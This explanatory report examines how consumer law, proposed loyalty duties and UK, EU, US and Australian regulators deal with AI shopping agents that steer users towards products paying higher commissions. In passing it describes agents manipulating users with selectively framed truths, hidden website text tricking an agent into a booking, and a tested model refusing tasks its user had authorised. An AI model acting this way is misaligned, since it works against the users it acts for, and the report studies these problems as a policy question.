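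Lewis Silkin, another law firm, interprets the CMA as saying that an agent is likely to breach the law if it steers consumers in a way that harms their economic interests. That interpretation is probably right as long as the commission stays secret.

### A commission disclosed in the terms

The case is harder if the supplier's terms and conditions include a sentence such as "We may prioritise partners that pay us a higher commission", but a sentence on page 14 is unlikely to be adequate disclosure. Information a trader hides counts as omitted. The CMA wrote in its statement on Muse that users need "the right information at the right time". The FTC likewise expects companies to put disclosures where people will notice them.

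The supplier could do better by having the agent add, just before the user approves the booking, that the Crown pays a higher commission than the Bell and that the Bell is quieter. If she still chooses the Crown, there is little to object to. But many disclosures would fall in between. "We may earn a commission on this booking" is true and easy to see, but it doesn't reveal that another hotel would have suited her better or that the commission influenced the choice.

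Even a clear disclosure may not protect consumers much, since labels and a warning made little difference in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues. A supplier could therefore comply with a duty to inform and still steer most of its users. This is the main limit of a law that forbids misleading people but imposes no duty of loyalty.

CMS expects that a term excluding all of the supplier's liability would be unfair and unenforceable under the rules on contract terms, so a user who suffered a loss could still make a claim. But striking out a term about commissions would not by itself oblige the agent to choose the Bell.

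### "Always your best deal"

A supplier's advertising can make the regulator's work much easier. If the supplier promises that its agent always finds the best deal, and the agent picks the Crown because of the commission, the promise is false, which makes it a misleading action in the UK and the EU and deception in the US. The CMA expects a supplier's marketing, its terms and the way its agent operates to be consistent, so a clause buried in the terms would not make up for the false promise.

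The closest precedent comes from Australia. The hotel comparison site Trivago advertised that it helped people find the best price for a room, but its ranking gave significant weight to the fees booking sites paid per click. In about two-thirds of listings, the top offer was not the cheapest. The Federal Court found in 2020 that Trivago had misled consumers, and it later imposed a penalty of A$44.7 million. The FTC brought a similar case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. According to the FTC, LendEDU called its rankings objective while selling places in them. The company paid $350,000 to settle in 2020.

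The Trivago case was relatively simple because anyone can check whether a room is the cheapest. The Crown and the Bell cost the same, so the two sides would argue about what "best" means, and the supplier might find a few guests who preferred the Crown's breakfast. The supplier can also easily reduce its legal risk by promising less. If it advertises only that its agent "helps you book hotels", the agent can make the same choices without contradicting the advertisement.

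### A bias that nobody intended

Now suppose the commission played no part. The agent picked the Crown because it was at the top of the page, and its training had given it the kind of position bias that Allouah and colleagues measured.

If the supplier falsely advertised "always your best deal", its good intentions are no excuse. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a travel agency whose brochure wrongly stated that certain hotels were available only through it. The agency had taken care to secure exclusive contracts, but the hotels had broken them. The court held that a false statement can be misleading even if the trader met its duty of care. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), it added that wrong information given by mistake to a single customer can be an unfair practice. An AI agent's hallucinated claim about one hotel room could therefore be an unfair practice,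 even if only one customer received it.

Without such a promise, a regulator would have to rely on professional diligence and show that a careful supplier would have found and corrected the bias. Published research makes this easier, because a supplier can hardly call position bias unforeseeable once researchers have measured it in well-known models. But a supplier that tested its agent, found the bias and reduced it as far as it could would have a good defence, even though the user still ended up in the noisier hotel.

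### Cases on AI products

In most of the cases they have brought over AI products so far, agencies have alleged that a company made false promises. The FTC announced five such cases in September 2024 as Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits. Three other cases concerned businesses that promised easy income from online shops, supposedly with the help of AI.

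The fifth company, Rytr, sold a writing assistant that could generate product reviews. It had made no false promise to its customers. The FTC argued instead that Rytr was giving others the means to deceive and that the service was itself unfair. According to the agency, a user who typed in a few words could receive a detailed review full of invented facts, and some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in January 2025. The order became final in December 2024 and barred Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews.

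A year later, the FTC set the order aside. It cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and concluded that the original complaint did not meet the requirements of the FTC Act and that the order burdened innovation. The agency now holds that selling a tool is not illegal merely because customers might misuse it. So if a company sold hotels a service for writing descriptions that exploit the biases of AI booking agents, the FTC would now be less likely to pursue the company than the hotels that used the service.

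The FTC continued to pursue false claims about AI in 2025. It made its order against DoNotPay final in February. Two months later, it acted against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when, according to the FTC, tests showed 53% on general writing. In August, it sued Air AI, which had told small businesses that its conversational AI could replace their sales staff. The reversal on Rytr narrowed what the FTC will attempt under Section 5, but the FTC can still act against companies that make false claims about what their own AI products can do.

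Italy's AGCM investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 for failing to warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. The omission concerned how the AI system behaves, and the AGCM closed the case after DeepSeek committed to improve its warnings.

The Australian and British cases against Microsoft involve Copilot, the company's AI assistant, but do not concern anything Copilot did. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 subscriptions in October 2024 and raised the price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 a year. It told about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal that they could pay more or cancel. The ACCC alleges that subscribers had a third option, a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but could find it only by starting to cancel. It brought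 the case in October 2025 and asked the Federal Court for penalties and redress. Microsoft apologised about a week later and offered refunds, as iTnews reported in *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*.

The CMA opened its own investigation on 27 July 2026. It is examining whether Microsoft gave British subscribers clear information before renewal about their options and the difference in cost, and it has made no finding (CMA, *Microsoft*, 2026). The CMA has opened 20 investigations since it gained the power to enforce consumer law directly in April 2025. *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026), by Cochrane, the CMA's executive director for consumer protection, lists only the Microsoft investigation under AI products.

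### Persuasion that states nothing false

In all of these cases, a company said something that a regulator can call false or left out a fact. An AI agent can do a lot of harm without doing either. Suppose the York agent shows its user both hotels and truthfully adds that a few guests at the Bell complained about the stairs, that the Crown is "full of character", and that rooms in York sell out fast in summer. The chatbots in the bookshop experiment sold sponsored books in much this way.

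A regulator could argue that the presentation as a whole deceives, since it stresses the Bell's few faults and passes over the Crown's. But every salesperson does this to some extent, and courts expect the average consumer to allow for it. The regulator could also invoke the ban on aggressive practices, since the agent may hold a position of power because it knows its user's habits, budget and worries. But the regulator would still have to show that the agent applied pressure and significantly limited her ability to make an informed decision, and a friendly remark about stairs is hardly evidence of either.

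The average consumer is a poor test when persuasion is personalised. A court can ask how a typical person would react to a poster because everyone sees the same one, but an agent can work out what persuades a particular user and say it only to her. If she is anxious about fire safety, a casual mention of the Bell's old wiring may decide where she books, even though an average guest would ignore it. The law's special protection for vulnerable groups helps only if a regulator can identify such a group she belongs to and show that the supplier could have foreseen the effect.

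To remedy this, the DSA Observatory (2026) has proposed widening EU law's definition of commercial practices to include all the influences, designs and interactions that people encounter online. It would also rewrite the standard of professional diligence to state explicitly that a company breaches it by exploiting a digital imbalance between itself and a consumer. A regulator could then build its case on how the supplier used what it knew about the user, without having to find a false statement. It would be hard to distinguish exploitation from the personalisation that makes an agent useful, since the same knowledge helps the agent find the user a quiet room.

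### Small losses and missing decisions

Harm from an agent may also be spread too thinly for anyone to notice. Suppose that steering moves 20,000 bookings out of a million from better hotels to ones like the Crown. At £10 a booking, the supplier earns an extra £200,000, and 20,000 customers each get a slightly worse hotel. Neither British nor European law sets a minimum loss, and American law allows small injuries to be added together, so the obstacle to enforcement is getting evidence.

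The Microsoft case in Australia shows that an agency normally relies on consumers noticing a problem and on many of them receiving the same message. Each subscriber stood to lose only A$40 or A$50 a year, but the total would exceed A$100 million if all 2.7 million paid the increase. The ACCC learned of the Classic plan largely from consumers who had found it while cancelling, and from discussions on sites such as Reddit. It could base its case on two emails and a blog post that had gone out to everyone. A guest at the Crown never sees the Bell, so she has nothing to report, and no two users receive quite the same message from an agent. The CMA and the other DRCF regulators have set up an online form for reporting problems with agents, but people can only report problems they notice.

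The main British test may also be hard to meet, because a regulator has to show that the practice is likely to change the average consumer's decision. If steering changes the choice of one user in fifty, the supplier could argue that the average user would have booked the same hotel anyway. The regulator might answer that nearly all users would have wanted to know about an undisclosed commission before relying on the agent. That answer is weaker when the agent steers users through subtle wording instead.

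The problem is more basic if the user makes no decision about the hotel. She might tell the agent to book anything suitable under £220 and give it a card to pay with. She still decided to sign up and to delegate, so a regulator could argue that she would have done neither if she had known about the commission. But the regulator could no longer point to a misleading offer that she approved. Malloch and Rust (2026), in *Custobots and consumer law*, ask whether the average consumer and transactional decision tests, which lawmakers designed around human behaviour, would still be appropriate in a market where agents deal with each other.

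Other parts of the law also assume that there is a person at the screen. In the UK and the EU, an online shop must give the consumer certain information immediately before she orders and get her explicit acknowledgement that she will have to pay. Whether an agent can acknowledge this for her is unsettled, according to *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper by the law professor Christoph Busch for the European think tank CERRE. Busch also notes that EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but gives no equivalent protection to the agents acting for them. Hidden text on the Crown's website could trick the agent into booking without anyone deceiving the user directly. He proposes building the required information, consent and redress into the technical protocols that agents and shops use to communicate, so that most transactions would comply automatically.

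### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which applies in every member state without national laws to implement it. The regulation would keep most of the existing tests and add nearly twenty specific duties, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

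For agents, the most important change may be a ban on designing or operating an online interface in ways likely to "deceive or manipulate" consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but only for online platforms. The new one would cover every trader with an online interface. Because it covers manipulation as well as deception, a regulator might not need to find a false statement. The Commission could also extend a list of forbidden designs without passing a new law, which would help if suppliers invented new ones. The EU's AI Act separately bans certain manipulative AI systems, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

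The proposal would also widen the definition of vulnerability to include a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a person's judgment. That might cover a user whose agent brings up insurance late at night because it has inferred that he is worried about money. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising does not. That article would protect minors and restrict the use of especially sensitive data, such as health or religion, but this category does not include money worries.

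Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, counts agents acting on people's behalf among the problems the proposal tackles, but criticises it for leaving too much of the work to users. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether it can deliver a high level of protection where agents are involved. In the York booking, the proposal would help most if the agent had talked its user into choosing the Crown. If she had left the choice to the agent, a regulator would still have to explain how the interface distorted her behaviour.

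The Act would let the Commission investigate widespread infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions and may change the text. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, so they would not apply to agents before late 2028 even if Parliament and the governments agreed within a year.

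## Could the law require an agent to be loyal?

A shop assistant who recommends a £34 kettle need not mention that another shop sells it for £30. He must not mislead the customer, but she knows he works for the shop. A buyer she had hired to get the kettle for her would have to put her interests before his own. Consumer law mostly treats the supplier of an AI agent like the shop assistant, so a supplier that clearly discloses its commissions can often keep steering users towards products that earn it commission. Several proposals would treat the supplier more like the hired buyer.

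### What human agents owe

A fiduciary is a person who undertakes to act for someone else in a position of trust, such as a trustee, a solicitor or an agent who negotiates purchases. A fiduciary must act in good faith in the client's best interests and must not make a secret profit from her position. When her interests conflict with the client's, she can go ahead only if the client knows the facts and agrees.

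Courts enforce these duties strictly. In 2004, a group of investors bought a hotel in Monte Carlo for €211.5 million. Cedar Capital, which negotiated for them, had arranged for the seller to pay it €10 million and had not properly told the investors. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the €10 million belonged to the investors, who did not have to show that they had paid too much.

If the supplier of the agent in the York example owed the same duty, the Crown's secret £16 commission would belong to the user, even if the Crown had been the better hotel. A regulator would still have to find the commission, but it would not have to argue about what an average consumer would have decided.

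### Why suppliers owe less

A human agent who overpaid because her company had a deal with the seller would breach the duty of loyalty, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out. Software can't breach that duty, because the law treats it as a tool. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) doubt that courts would place the duty on the company behind the software instead, since an agency relationship normally requires the client to have direct control over what the agent does.

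Companies could voluntarily accept a duty of loyalty, but the largest ones have not. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted such a duty and all left most of the risk of relying on the product with the user. Paying for a better plan generally made no difference. By contrast, companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because lawyers could otherwise lose the legal privilege that protects their clients' communications.

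English courts seem unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty on an unwilling supplier. In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who had arranged loans for their customers and taken commissions from the lenders were not fiduciaries. The court reasoned that a dealer is pursuing its own interest in selling a car and does not undertake to put that interest aside.

The supplier of a personal AI agent is in a somewhat different position, since it offers to act for the user and may have nothing of its own to sell. Some relationships, such as trusteeship, are fiduciary by definition, but others become fiduciary because of how the parties behave. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that a company can undertake to act for its users through the design of its product. On this view, a company whose assistant is presented as attentive to users' interests and invites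 them to rely on it has made an undertaking that its terms and conditions can't simply cancel. The undertaking is stronger when the assistant's purpose is more sensitive, when users disclose more to it and when they are meant to use it for longer. Even the supplier of a general-purpose assistant could therefore become a fiduciary after months of ordinary use.

The argument fits Muse and Dots better than it fits a car dealer. But a court would have to give more weight to how a product presents itself than to its contract. A supplier would also point out that millions of people use free services without assuming the company has put its profits aside.

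### From information fiduciaries to loyal agents

Proposals to apply fiduciary duties to technology companies predate AI agents. In 2016, Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed treating online companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries". They would owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though lighter ones than a doctor owes a patient. Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard gave the example of a map service, which could not call a route to the airport the best one simply because it passed a pancake restaurant that had paid $20.

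Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog went further in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They would bar companies from processing data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Because this duty would cover design as well as data, it could apply to an agent's instructions and training even if the supplier kept every private detail confidential.

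Newer proposals deal with agents directly. They differ mainly in whether a supplier could keep a conflict of interest once it has disclosed it.

The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts model legislation, would generally allow this. In 2025 it published model rules for "digital assistants" that make contracts for consumers, and *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the main ones. Under Article 6, the consumer must be able to confirm a contract or object to it, unless she opts out. Article 12 requires the supplier to disclose conflicts of interest, and Article 15 requires it to warn users if it learns that a trader is a problem. Under Article 22, a consumer is not always bound when her assistant does something she could not reasonably have expected.

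The European Law Institute's *Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* discussed a stricter rule on conflicts of interest, which would have allowed an assistant to serve only one side of a deal, but noted that this could affect assistants built into shopping platforms and smart products. A European Commission official at the webinar found even the milder final version too rigid in places. Twigg-Flesner (2025), who helped draft the rules, recommends them as a template for the UK in *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law*. The rules have no legal force unless a legislature adopts them or companies write them into contracts.

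CERRE's July 2026 paper, also by one of the drafters, suggests that conflicts of interest may require "loyalty by design" obligations as well as transparency. It does not define these obligations, and CERRE's summary does not include loyalty among its three priorities, which are legal certainty for agents' contracts, protection built into technical protocols, and proportionate rules. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the paper's series but were not responsible for the paper's contents.

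Loyal Agents, a joint project of Stanford and the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, aims to make agents act in the consumer's best interests by design, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*. Greenwood's report for the project proposes a contract in which the supplier accepts specific duties that outsiders can test, such as never letting a seller's payment influence a recommendation without disclosing it. Greenwood gave such a contract to GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, and tested it on 40 consumer scenarios. An AI judge passed 33 of the answers. In some of the failures, the model was too cautious and refused tasks that the user had authorised. The model passed the only two scenarios that really tested whether a seller's payment could sway it, but two are too few to show that a written duty would withstand a supplier's contrary instructions.

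Genasci Smith and colleagues want legislation. Their version of the duty would fall on both the company that trains the model and the one that offers the agent, and would apply only to tasks the user has delegated. The companies would have to:

- disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions;
- prevent steering that materially undermines the user's interests;
- get informed consent before using the agent's data for anything other than the user's task;
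- get the user's approval for certain high-stakes actions.

They would start with healthcare and finance, so the York hotel booking might have to wait.

### The AI AGENT Act

The most developed bill is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026. It would require large platforms to open their services to outside agents that register with the FTC, and it would impose duties on those agents in return. The June discussion draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would bar an agent from benefiting itself to the user's detriment, causing the user foreseeable harm, or going against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The agent also could not use personal data for advertising, and it would have to keep records that the user can see. No contract or form of consent could waive these duties.

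The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) calls this a "duty of loyalty", but the draft is weaker than the law on human fiduciaries. It does not forbid secret commissions as such. If the Crown and the Bell had been equally good, the supplier could apparently have kept the £16. The draft also refers to a benefit to the agent, which is software, and leaves the FTC or a court to decide whether a benefit to the company counts.

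The penalties could still be severe, because every affected user would count as a separate violation and the FTC can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of this type. For 20,000 steered bookings, the theoretical maximum would exceed $1 billion.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill is written for agents that use a dedicated access point on each platform. The bill does not address an agent that operates the user's browser and appears to the platform to be the user. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

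### Shareholders and business models

Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known case against information fiduciaries in a 2019 article, two years before Khan became chair of the FTC. They argued that the directors of a typical American company already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and can't also be loyal to its users if the company earns its money by exploiting their data and attention. They also feared that a vague duty would make dominant platforms look trustworthy and distract legislators from reducing their power.

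Balkin replied that directors have to obey the law while pursuing profit, so a statutory duty to users would take priority. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that companies in healthcare and finance already owe duties to patients and clients that sometimes override those to shareholders. This answers the legal objection fairly well, but the one about business models is harder, because a company whose income depends on steering users would have to find other income or interpret loyalty very loosely.

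A loyalty rule could therefore make free agents harder to fund. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites the shopping service Daydream, which takes a 20% commission on sales. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the Warner bill to push suppliers towards subscriptions and flat fees, which would exclude some people who can't pay. Muse would probably have to change more than an agent funded by subscriptions, because it is free for most purposes and Meta plans to charge sellers. But Meta could keep the payments secret from the agent and charge every seller the same percentage, which would give the company less reason to care which shop users chose.

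### What is "best" for the user?

Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets one that costs far more than he expected. Judges can't easily decide whether this was disloyal, because "good" might mean quiet, central or cheap. The problem gets worse when an agent serves many people. The European Law Institute's interim report describes a hypothetical rental site whose assistant could either find each flat-hunter the closest match or spread the flats so that as many people as possible get an acceptable one.

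Supporters of loyalty rules can reply that a court could ask only whether the supplier let its own interests influence the choice, without having to identify the best hotel. The High Court of Australia took a similar view of fiduciary duties in general in 1996, when it held that they forbid disloyalty but do not require the fiduciary to secure the best result. An agent's honest mistakes about noise or breakfast would not breach such a duty. An outright ban on commissions from sellers would be simpler still, since nobody would have to prove that the money influenced the choice.

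Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) objects to making "single-minded loyalty" the goal because agents should also serve wider interests. An agent that reserves tables at ten restaurants and cancels nine at the last minute is loyal to its user but harms others. But a law could require agents to put users ahead of the companies that supply them without also putting users ahead of restaurants. Human fiduciaries also owe their clients loyalty, but they are not allowed to break the law for them.

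### Is disclosure enough?

A duty to disclose conflicts is less burdensome than a duty of loyalty, and it leaves the choice to the user. But people are bad at adjusting for a conflict of interest they know about. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

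People can also overreact to disclosure. In 2004, FTC economists tested a proposed rule that would have made mortgage brokers, but not lenders, disclose their commissions. The disclosure led many participants to avoid the broker's loan even when it was cheaper.

Both groups at least knew that someone was advising them. An agent's user may have allowed it to act without asking, as Genasci Smith and colleagues note, so disclosure is weakest for the agents with the most independence. The bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that disclosure may have little effect even when the user makes the final choice.

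### Advisers, brokers and booking systems

Some trades already have rules that demand loyalty or neutrality, and each handles payments differently.

| Trade | Main duty | Payment from sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Investment advice (UK) | Recommend suitable products in the client's best interests | Banned for most retail investment advice |
| Insurance broking (UK and EU) | Act in the customer's best interests | Allowed, unless it conflicts with that duty |
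| Airline booking systems (EU) | Display flights neutrally | Allowed, but it must not bias the display |

Since the end of 2012, British investment advisers have had to charge their clients instead of taking commissions from product providers. They must also learn about a client's finances and aims before recommending anything. An agent under the same rules would have to ask about the user's budget and priorities, and its supplier could not take money from the Crown or the Bell. The drawback is the cost. Several banks stopped advising customers with small savings around the time of the ban, and in 2024 fewer than one British adult in ten took regulated financial advice. A fee of several hundred pounds may be worth paying for pension advice, but nobody would pay it for help choosing a kettle. An AI agent is much cheaper to run than a human adviser, so a ban on commissions might exclude fewer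 people.

Insurance brokers already work under a softer rule. A broker usually acts for the customer but gets its commission from the insurer, and it must tell the customer how it is paid. The EU's Insurance Distribution Directive forbids pay arrangements that conflict with the customer's best interests. Under such a rule, the York agent's supplier could still take commissions, but it would struggle to justify earning 8% from one hotel and 3% from the other unless it could show that the difference did not affect the agent. Agents could still be offered free of charge, but a regulator would have to examine the payments.

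Airlines built the first computerised booking systems and used them to favour their own flights. The president of American Airlines told Congress in the 1980s that the company had created its system to gain this advantage. US regulators banned the bias in 1984 and dropped the rules twenty years later, after the airlines had sold their stakes in the systems. The EU still requires a neutral main display, where the ranking can't depend on which airline operates the flight.

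Neutrality is easier to check than loyalty, because a regulator can compare a ranking of flights with their prices, departure times and durations. It would suit an agent that lists flights or televisions, but it would suit the York booking less well, since there is no neutral way to rank hotels by comfort and the user wanted one good room rather than a list. A neutral ranking also mainly protects competing sellers. For example, sorting every flight by price treats all airlines fairly but does not help a traveller who can't fly before noon.

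Financial regulators may apply their existing duties to agents first. The Consumer Duty set by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires regulated firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA's *The Mills Review* backs that approach for AI and warns against rushing to write new rules. An agent that arranges insurance may well fall within the FCA's rules, but one that buys kettles does not. Consumer Reports has tried to fill part of the gap with a voluntary standard, *The Consumer Finance AI Standard*. It includes a duty of loyalty, under which the AI works for the customer and not the company.

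### Getting there without new law

In the US, the FTC could try to treat disloyalty as an unfair practice. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the FTC's recent cases against manipulative website design and excessive data collection could serve as precedents, but they say it is unclear which conduct by an agent would qualify. The FTC would have to prove substantial injury each time, which fiduciary law does not require. In the UK, the CMA could argue that a careful supplier would not let commissions influence an agent. That argument is weak as long as the leading companies do not promise loyalty in their terms, because the standard for a careful supplier depends partly on honest market practice.

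British courts can act against a large hidden commission on a loan without finding that anyone was a fiduciary. In the car finance ruling, the Supreme Court rejected the fiduciary claims but still found one customer's loan unfair, partly because the undisclosed commission was 55% of the total charge for credit. This power comes from the Consumer Credit Act's rules on unfair relationships between lenders and borrowers. It covers only credit agreements, so it would not help the guest in York.

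Contract law may do more if the supplier makes a promise. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about a service can become a term of the contract if she relies on it when deciding to sign up. A supplier that advertises an agent as working "only for you" might make loyalty a term of the contract. Greenwood's model contract would make the promise explicit. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes the European Law Institute's work to develop standard terms for digital assistants by March 2027.

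A regulator that suspects a breach can also ask for an enforceable undertaking, in which the company agrees to change its conduct and faces penalties if it does not. The terms could be stricter than a court would order. For example, a supplier might agree to charge all sellers the same commission, keep data on commissions out of its agent's prompts and training, and record the offers the agent rejected. The FTC's settlements work in a similar way and often last 20 years, although the agency can release a company much sooner, as it did with Rytr. Such agreements could make particular agents more loyal, but they bind only the companies that sign them, so a duty covering every supplier would need legislation.

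## What can regulators do before an agent is launched?

In the UK, a company needs official approval to sell a new medicine but not to launch an AI agent. Competition and consumer regulators approve some large mergers in advance, but they don't license products. Before a launch they can only publish guidance, issue warnings and negotiate, backed by the threat of a later investigation and fine.

British law allows the CMA to act against an unfair practice that a company is likely to engage in. But the CMA would need evidence of what the agent was going to do, and there is little of that before anyone outside the company has used it. The FTC has a similar problem. A company can ask it for an advisory opinion on a plan, but the FTC normally declines if answering would require extensive investigation or testing, and an agent's loyalty is hard to judge without either.

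### A year of preparation in the UK

British regulators began preparing about a year before Muse arrived. The DRCF's *Call for Views* (2025) invited comments on agents by 6 November 2025. The DRCF can't give orders and is not a legal entity, so each response counted as sent to all four of its members: the CMA, the FCA, the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Information Commission (ICO), which enforces data protection law.

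Small companies told the DRCF that they needed clearer guidance on privacy rules. Organisations also wanted regulators to rely on existing law rather than new legislation specific to agents, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The law firm Wiggin reports that the DRCF suggested companies could release new capabilities in stages, with real-time monitoring.

The DRCF published its foresight paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, on 31 March 2026. It stressed that the paper was not policy and that regulation should be "an enabler of, not a barrier to, innovation". But the regulators also agreed that agents fall under existing law, and they noted that undisclosed partnerships could shape an agent's behaviour. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) treated the paper as a quiet warning to businesses and advised them, for example, to limit agents' access to data and systems. Guidance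 with no legal force can therefore influence companies, at least those that take legal advice.

Meta told the FCA in October that it planned to launch Muse in the UK. On 30 October, the DRCF's members published their joint statement on personal AI agents. They wrote that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it" (quoted in KBY Technologies, *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, 2026). On the same day, the CMA (2026) opened a competition investigation into whether Meta's terms unfairly harm news publishers and other content businesses. The case does not concern Muse, but it meant that Meta was negotiating with an agency that had just shown it was willing to act against the company.

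By 9 November, the press was reporting that Meta's Muse AI assistant would launch in the UK within weeks (Ingham, 2026). A week later, the DRCF (2026) published a letter from the four regulators to the Chancellor and other ministers. The regulators wrote that some companies had come to them early, but that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Tom Loosemore, who helped set up the UK's Government Digital Service, quotes the passage in *Latest Agentic Score* (2026).

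KBY Technologies, which relied on two published summaries of the letter, reports that the regulators expected companies to check before launch whether they needed authorisation and to guard against fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. Banks and telecoms companies that make deals with agents' suppliers would still have their own obligations to customers. The letter could not oblige anyone to talk to the regulators, but publishing the complaint put some pressure on companies to do so.

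### What the regulators got from Meta

Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November. The CMA said that day that it had talked to Meta for several weeks about reflecting consumers' statutory rights in Muse's terms, and that Meta had then changed the terms "to make them fairer for consumers". Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) points out that the CMA did not say which clauses Meta changed. The word "required" in that headline is an overstatement, since the CMA said only that the changes followed its talks.

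According to *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent* (Stenlund, 2026), the British terms should make clear that Meta must provide the service with reasonable care and professional diligence. They should also warn that Muse may give wrong answers or fail to carry out tasks as intended. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, service contracts already include a duty of reasonable care and skill, so the first change probably put in writing a right users already had. This is still useful, because people who can't find a right in the contract may assume they don't have it. The warning helps users too, but it may also help Meta if one of them complains.

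The CMA did not claim to have tested or approved Muse, or to have changed how Muse chooses between sellers. It also did not announce any promise from Meta about the fees Meta plans to charge sellers. The CMA said it would continue its talks with Meta and closely review how Muse "is presented and functions in practice". It could therefore still look for steering, but only while people are using the product.

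The ICO got Meta to commit to oversight of Muse after its launch. In *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), ICO chief executive Paul Arnold said Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme that would let the ICO scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback. An agent that reads its user's email also reads messages from people who never signed up for it, and the ICO had told Meta that the wider public, not only Muse's users, must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data.

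The FCA offered to test Muse with Meta in the FCA's own test environment, to see how the agent deals with ordinary consumers and what might go wrong when it makes payments. Meta declined, according to Stenlund's account of remarks by Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, at a panel discussion on launch day. Payne said such tests normally take weeks or months to prepare, and Meta had told the FCA of its plans only the month before. Joining the test would probably have delayed the launch, and no law obliged Meta to take part. Meta said its talks with the regulators had been constructive and would continue.

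### Where a company does need permission

The FCA has one power before launch that the CMA lacks, because companies need its authorisation for many financial activities. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies cannot avoid this requirement by calling themselves technology providers. The FCA published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on the day Muse arrived. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investments. Some agents may need authorisation from the start, while others may need it later as their suppliers add features.

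This requirement may already have limited what Muse does. According to FintecDaily's *Meta(META.US)个人AI助理Muse登陆英国惹恼金融业* (2026), a Meta spokesperson said the British version cannot yet access bank or financial information, and that Meta was talking to regulators about how to offer such features legally. Meta has not said that the FCA made it leave these features out. But it is holding back the banking features, for which it might need permission, even though it launched the shopping features after declining a voluntary test.

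The FCA authorises companies to carry on particular activities, so even an authorised supplier would not need approval for each new version of its agent.

### Testing in a sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a product under a regulator's supervision before offering it widely. The FCA opened its sandbox in 2016. Companies can test a product on a limited number of real customers, and the FCA can give them restricted authorisation or guidance on how its rules apply. Both sides learn how the product behaves. In a recent group of tests, companies planning to issue stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency) tried out proposed rules, and the results informed the final policy.

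AI is now the most common technology in applications to the FCA's innovation services, which include the sandbox. The FCA reports in *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) that 37% of applications involved AI, up from 31% in 2025, and that 92% of the companies were using the services for the first time.

Start-ups have good reasons to apply to a regulatory sandbox. They often need authorisation, and economists at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that companies admitted to the FCA's sandbox later raised about 15% more capital than comparable companies. The companies with the most users may have the least reason to take part, since a company like Meta needs neither the money nor the publicity.

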